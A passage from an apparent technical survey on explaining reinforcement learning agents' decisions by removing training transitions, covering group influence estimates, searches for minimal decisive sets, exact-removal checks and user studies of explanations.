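Neural Q-networks have no comparable guarantee, so we have to measure the error. We could choose 19 transitions at random, remove each one exactly, and record how far its estimate was from the exact result. If we then choose a twentieth at random, the chance that its error exceeds the largest of the 19 is at most 5%. This bound does not hold for a transition we picked because it had an extreme score. Such transitions tend to have higher leverage and therefore larger errors, so we still need exact removal for any transition we intend to name in an explanation.

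Close decisions are difficult with any method. The median gap on the full driving task of Irfan and colleagues was 0.009, so an error bound of 0.01 would leave more than half of the decisions undecided, even for a transition with no effect.

### When single removals mislead

Suppose a driving agent has braked three times in some state, with rewards of 40, −20 and −20, and has driven straight three times, with rewards of −100, −100 and 10. Every attempt ended the episode, and each action's Q-value is the average of its rewards. The Q-value is 0 for braking and −63.3 for driving straight, a gap of 63.3, so the agent brakes.

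| Removed | Gap if single effects added up | Actual gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| one crash | 45.0 | 45.0 | brake |
| the reward of 40 | 43.3 | 43.3 | brake |
| the reward of 40 and one crash | 25.0 | 25.0 | brake |
| both crashes | 26.7 | −10.0 | straight |

Removing either crash alone closes less than a third of the gap, but removing both reverses the choice. The crashes are partly redundant, because either one is enough to keep the average low. If the agent had never made the third, successful attempt, the average would be −100 with one crash or both, so each crash would have a removal effect of zero.

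Hu and colleagues call this amplification and give a formula for it in linear regression. If the data contain c identical copies of an example with leverage h, removing them all has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Each crash here has a leverage of 1/3, so the ratio for two copies is 4, and indeed the gap falls by 73.3 instead of 18.3. The algebra is the same for a linear Q-function, but there the leverage can be negative or above 1, and the ratio may then be smaller than c.

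The effects of removing experiences can amplify each other even when the experiences aren't copies. Removing t1 and t3 from the running example leaves only t2, which describes a reward of 1 per step forever, so Q(A) rises to 10. The joint effect is +9.167, while the two separate effects add up to only +4.243.

Effects can also cancel. In a regression example from Hu and colleagues, removing the two points with the largest individual effects changed the prediction less than removing just one of them. The transitions with the largest individual effects therefore may not be the most influential group, even if each effect is computed exactly.

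### How well first-order estimates work for groups

The first-order estimate of a group's effect is the sum of the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this estimate in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression models for five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the task hard by choosing groups whose members were likely to affect the model in similar ways, such as examples with similar features or with strong influence on the same test example.

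The estimates ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a lot. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86 for actual data sources, which were the crowdworkers who had written sentences for a language dataset.

If an estimate has the right sign but understates the effect of removing an experience, we can trust the action-gap test when it predicts that the choice will change, but a prediction that the choice will stay the same may be wrong. Koh and colleagues point out that estimates tend to overstate the effect of adding data, so in that case the prediction that the choice will stay the same is safer.

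However, Koh and colleagues also show that neither pattern has to hold. In data they constructed for the purpose, some estimates had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation. The ranking could fail even when each group they removed consisted of copies of a single point, because the estimate is much too small for groups with few similar points left in the data. In the running example, t3 is such a case because it is the only recorded exit from a loop. They studied only convex models, which have a single best fit, and leave open whether neural networks behave the same way.

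The Newton step is a more accurate approximation than an influence function. It uses the same gradients but recomputes the matrix of second derivatives without the removed group. For a Q-network, we would subtract the group's terms from the matrix A before solving. The result is exact if the Q-function is linear and the policy is fixed. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the Newton step was close to the true effects on most datasets, so most of the error in the influence estimates came from using a matrix that still contained the removed data.

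We can see how much this matters with the two crashes. First-order influence estimates their joint effect on the gap as −24.4, a third of the true value. That figure is the first term of a series,

−24.4 × (1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + …) = −73.3

where 2/3 is the sum of the two leverages. Stopping after the second term, as second-order group influence does, gives −40.7. Only with the fifth term does the sum pass −63.3 and predict that the agent drives straight. The Newton step gives the whole sum at once. For linear Q-functions, it also works in cases where the series does not converge.

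*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the error of the Newton step for k examples removed at random from n is proportional to kd/n², apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Doubling the group would double the error, and doubling the dataset would cut it to a quarter. This rate applies to groups drawn at random. A group we select because it changes a decision is likely to contain unusual transitions, so its error could be larger.

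### Searching for the smallest decisive set

A decisive set is a group of transitions whose removal changes the choice. The smallest one is a natural explanation because every transition in it is needed for the change. In supervised learning, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a classifier's prediction. Using influence functions, they often found relatively small sets for simple text classifiers. They suggest that someone affected by a prediction could contest it by arguing that the examples in such a set are irrelevant or wrongly labelled.

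They also use the size of the set to measure robustness, and found that it was related to the classifier's predicted probability but carried different information. Likewise, a large gap between Q-values does not mean that a decision is robust. The driving agent's gap of 6.14 in favour of braking was hundreds of times the median gap, yet it depended on one crash.

Testing every possible set would take too long, so a practical search removes transitions one at a time:

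1. Estimate each transition's effect on the action gap.
2. Remove the transition that lowers the gap most, and refit or replay.
3. If the agent still makes the same choice, recompute the estimates on the remaining data and repeat from step 2.
4. Once the choice changes, put back each removed transition in turn. If the choice stays changed without removing it, leave it in the data.

Hu and colleagues compared the recomputation in step 3 with ranking all examples once and removing them from the top. They tested linear regression on the strength of concrete, logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on handwritten digits. In all three, recomputing produced sets with greater influence on average, for every set size they tried. It helps most against cancellation, because each new estimate accounts for the examples already removed.

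The search can still start with the wrong transition. In the braking example, it first removes the reward of 40, because that lowers the gap by 20, while removing a crash lowers it by 18.3. It then has to remove both crashes too, for three in total. Putting the reward back leaves the gap at −10, so step 4 reduces the set to the two crashes. Step 4 guarantees only that putting back any one of the remaining transitions would restore the original choice. A smaller set of entirely different transitions may exist.

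If a shortlist contains 30 transitions, we can also test all 435 pairs and 4,060 triples exactly, which is easy for a linear Q-function. But identical crashes that have no effect on their own would never reach the shortlist, so it is better to group near copies together before scoring them. Irfan and colleagues similarly group candidates by action and event or by episode, and note that the resulting set is the smallest only among those candidates.

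We can also search for the fewest rewards to correct instead of the fewest transitions to remove. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, did the same for labels in binary classifiers with convex losses and found that changing fewer than 2% of them was always enough to reverse a prediction. For a Q-function, correcting a reward doesn't change the transition's next state or whether the episode ended there, so the set of rewards to correct may differ from the set of transitions to remove.

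### Checking an explanation by exact removal

Estimates are most useful for deciding which transitions to test. The following procedure produces an explanation that no longer depends on them:

1. Before computing any scores, write down the decision, the alternative action and the kind of removal.
2. Use the estimates to make a shortlist of perhaps 20 transitions or groups, including any that the action-gap test leaves undecided by a narrow margin.
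3. Remove each item on the shortlist exactly, by replaying the log for a table or by a paired retraining run for a network.
4. Remove random transitions or groups of the same size, some from the whole store and some from the same state and action.
5. For a network, repeat the important removals with new random seeds.
6. Remove at least 60 random transitions from outside the shortlist, one at a time, and count how many change the choice.

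The comparison with random removals shows whether the named transitions are special. If a third of the random removals also change the agent's decision, presenting a particular crash as the reason would be misleading, even if the agent would have acted differently without it. For a Q-table, removing other transitions from the same state and action is a stricter comparison than removing distant ones, as Irfan and colleagues showed with their controls.

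We can repeat training with different seeds to check whether the explanation applies to this type of agent or only to one training run. Hu and colleagues averaged their neural-network effects over five models, which is enough to reduce noise in an average but not to establish how often a choice changes. Even if removing a crash changes the choice in all five runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it does so in more than 55% of runs. We should also check how often the agent makes the original choice when trained on all the data. If it brakes in only six runs out of ten, there is no stable preference for braking to explain.

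We use the random sample from outside the shortlist to estimate how much the shortlist missed. Suppose a fraction p of the transitions outside it would change the choice if removed. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.049. So if none of the 60 removals changes the choice, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the transitions outside the shortlist would change it.

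In a buffer of a million transitions, however, 5% is 50,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 removals without a miss. It would be more efficient to draw a second sample from the transitions where misses are most likely, such as those with high leverage, those that are the only record of an action, and those from states the agent can reach within a few steps of the decision. Neither sample tests the removal of groups, so both could miss two crashes that hide each other's effect. For a Q-table of moderate size, exhaustive replay makes sampling unnecessary.

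Liu and colleagues tested the rankings of PPO records, and Hiraoka and colleagues checked the signs, but we can't tell from these results how often such methods would correctly predict a changed choice in a Q-network.

### Do these explanations help people?

An explanation can be correct without helping anyone understand the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends testing understanding by what people can do with an explanation. It describes two such tasks, in which people predict the agent's next action or identify its goal.

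In the only user study here that selected experiences by testing the effect of removing them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues with 20 people instead of 10. For each of two states in a grid world, participants saw the agent's action and four trajectories: two from the cluster whose removal had changed the action (the attributed trajectories), one from another cluster and one chosen at random. When asked which trajectory best explained the action, about 72.5% picked an attributed one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Participants identified all the attributed trajectories in about 63% of cases.

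Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the sample too small to confirm that people can recognize the trajectories behind a decision. The task also measured whether the attributions matched people's intuitions, not whether seeing them improved understanding. A correct attribution to a distant trajectory could score badly because few people would guess it.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one of its decisions, a task with a right answer. The agents were DQNs trained to play Ms. Pacman with four different reward functions, such as one for eating dots and one for losing a life quickly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

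| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting the parts of the screen that matter most | 22.5% |

This is encouraging for explanations that use past experience. But Towers and colleagues chose the videos by similarity to the current situation and did not measure whether the experience in them had influenced the agent. A video also shows what the agent did next, which may reveal its goal directly. A single influential transition would show much less of this. Accuracy with the videos varied with the goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

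For all four kinds of explanation, participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanation were unrelated to how often they identified the goal. Researchers who only ask people whether an explanation is helpful could therefore favour one that teaches them nothing.

There is also evidence that people use information about events more readily than Q-values. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained extra networks alongside an agent to track how strongly each source of reward affected each state. Their explanations contrast two routes in words, for example, by saying that one passes close to dangerous blue obstacles. In a grid task, each of 81 people saw one of three kinds of explanation or none, then predicted which way the agent would go in two further episodes.

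With these explanations, 86% of participants got both predictions right, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values for the two routes, 63% of those who saw a heatmap of values and 55% of those with no explanation. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. When participants described their reasoning, 71% of the first group used the kind of information the explanation contained, but only 28% of those given Q-values did. A passenger may therefore learn little from being told that a gap falls from 6.14 to −1.49 unless we also describe the crash behind it.

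The explanations in that study identify sources of reward, not individual transitions, and the agent learned a policy directly instead of acting on a Q-function. To test removal effects as explanations, we could show one group of people transitions that exact removal showed to be decisive, show a second group similar transitions whose removal had no effect, and show a third group no transitions. We would then ask everyone to predict the agent's actions in new states. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 86% and 67%, this test would need about 75 people per group, compared with the 19 to 21 per group in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study.
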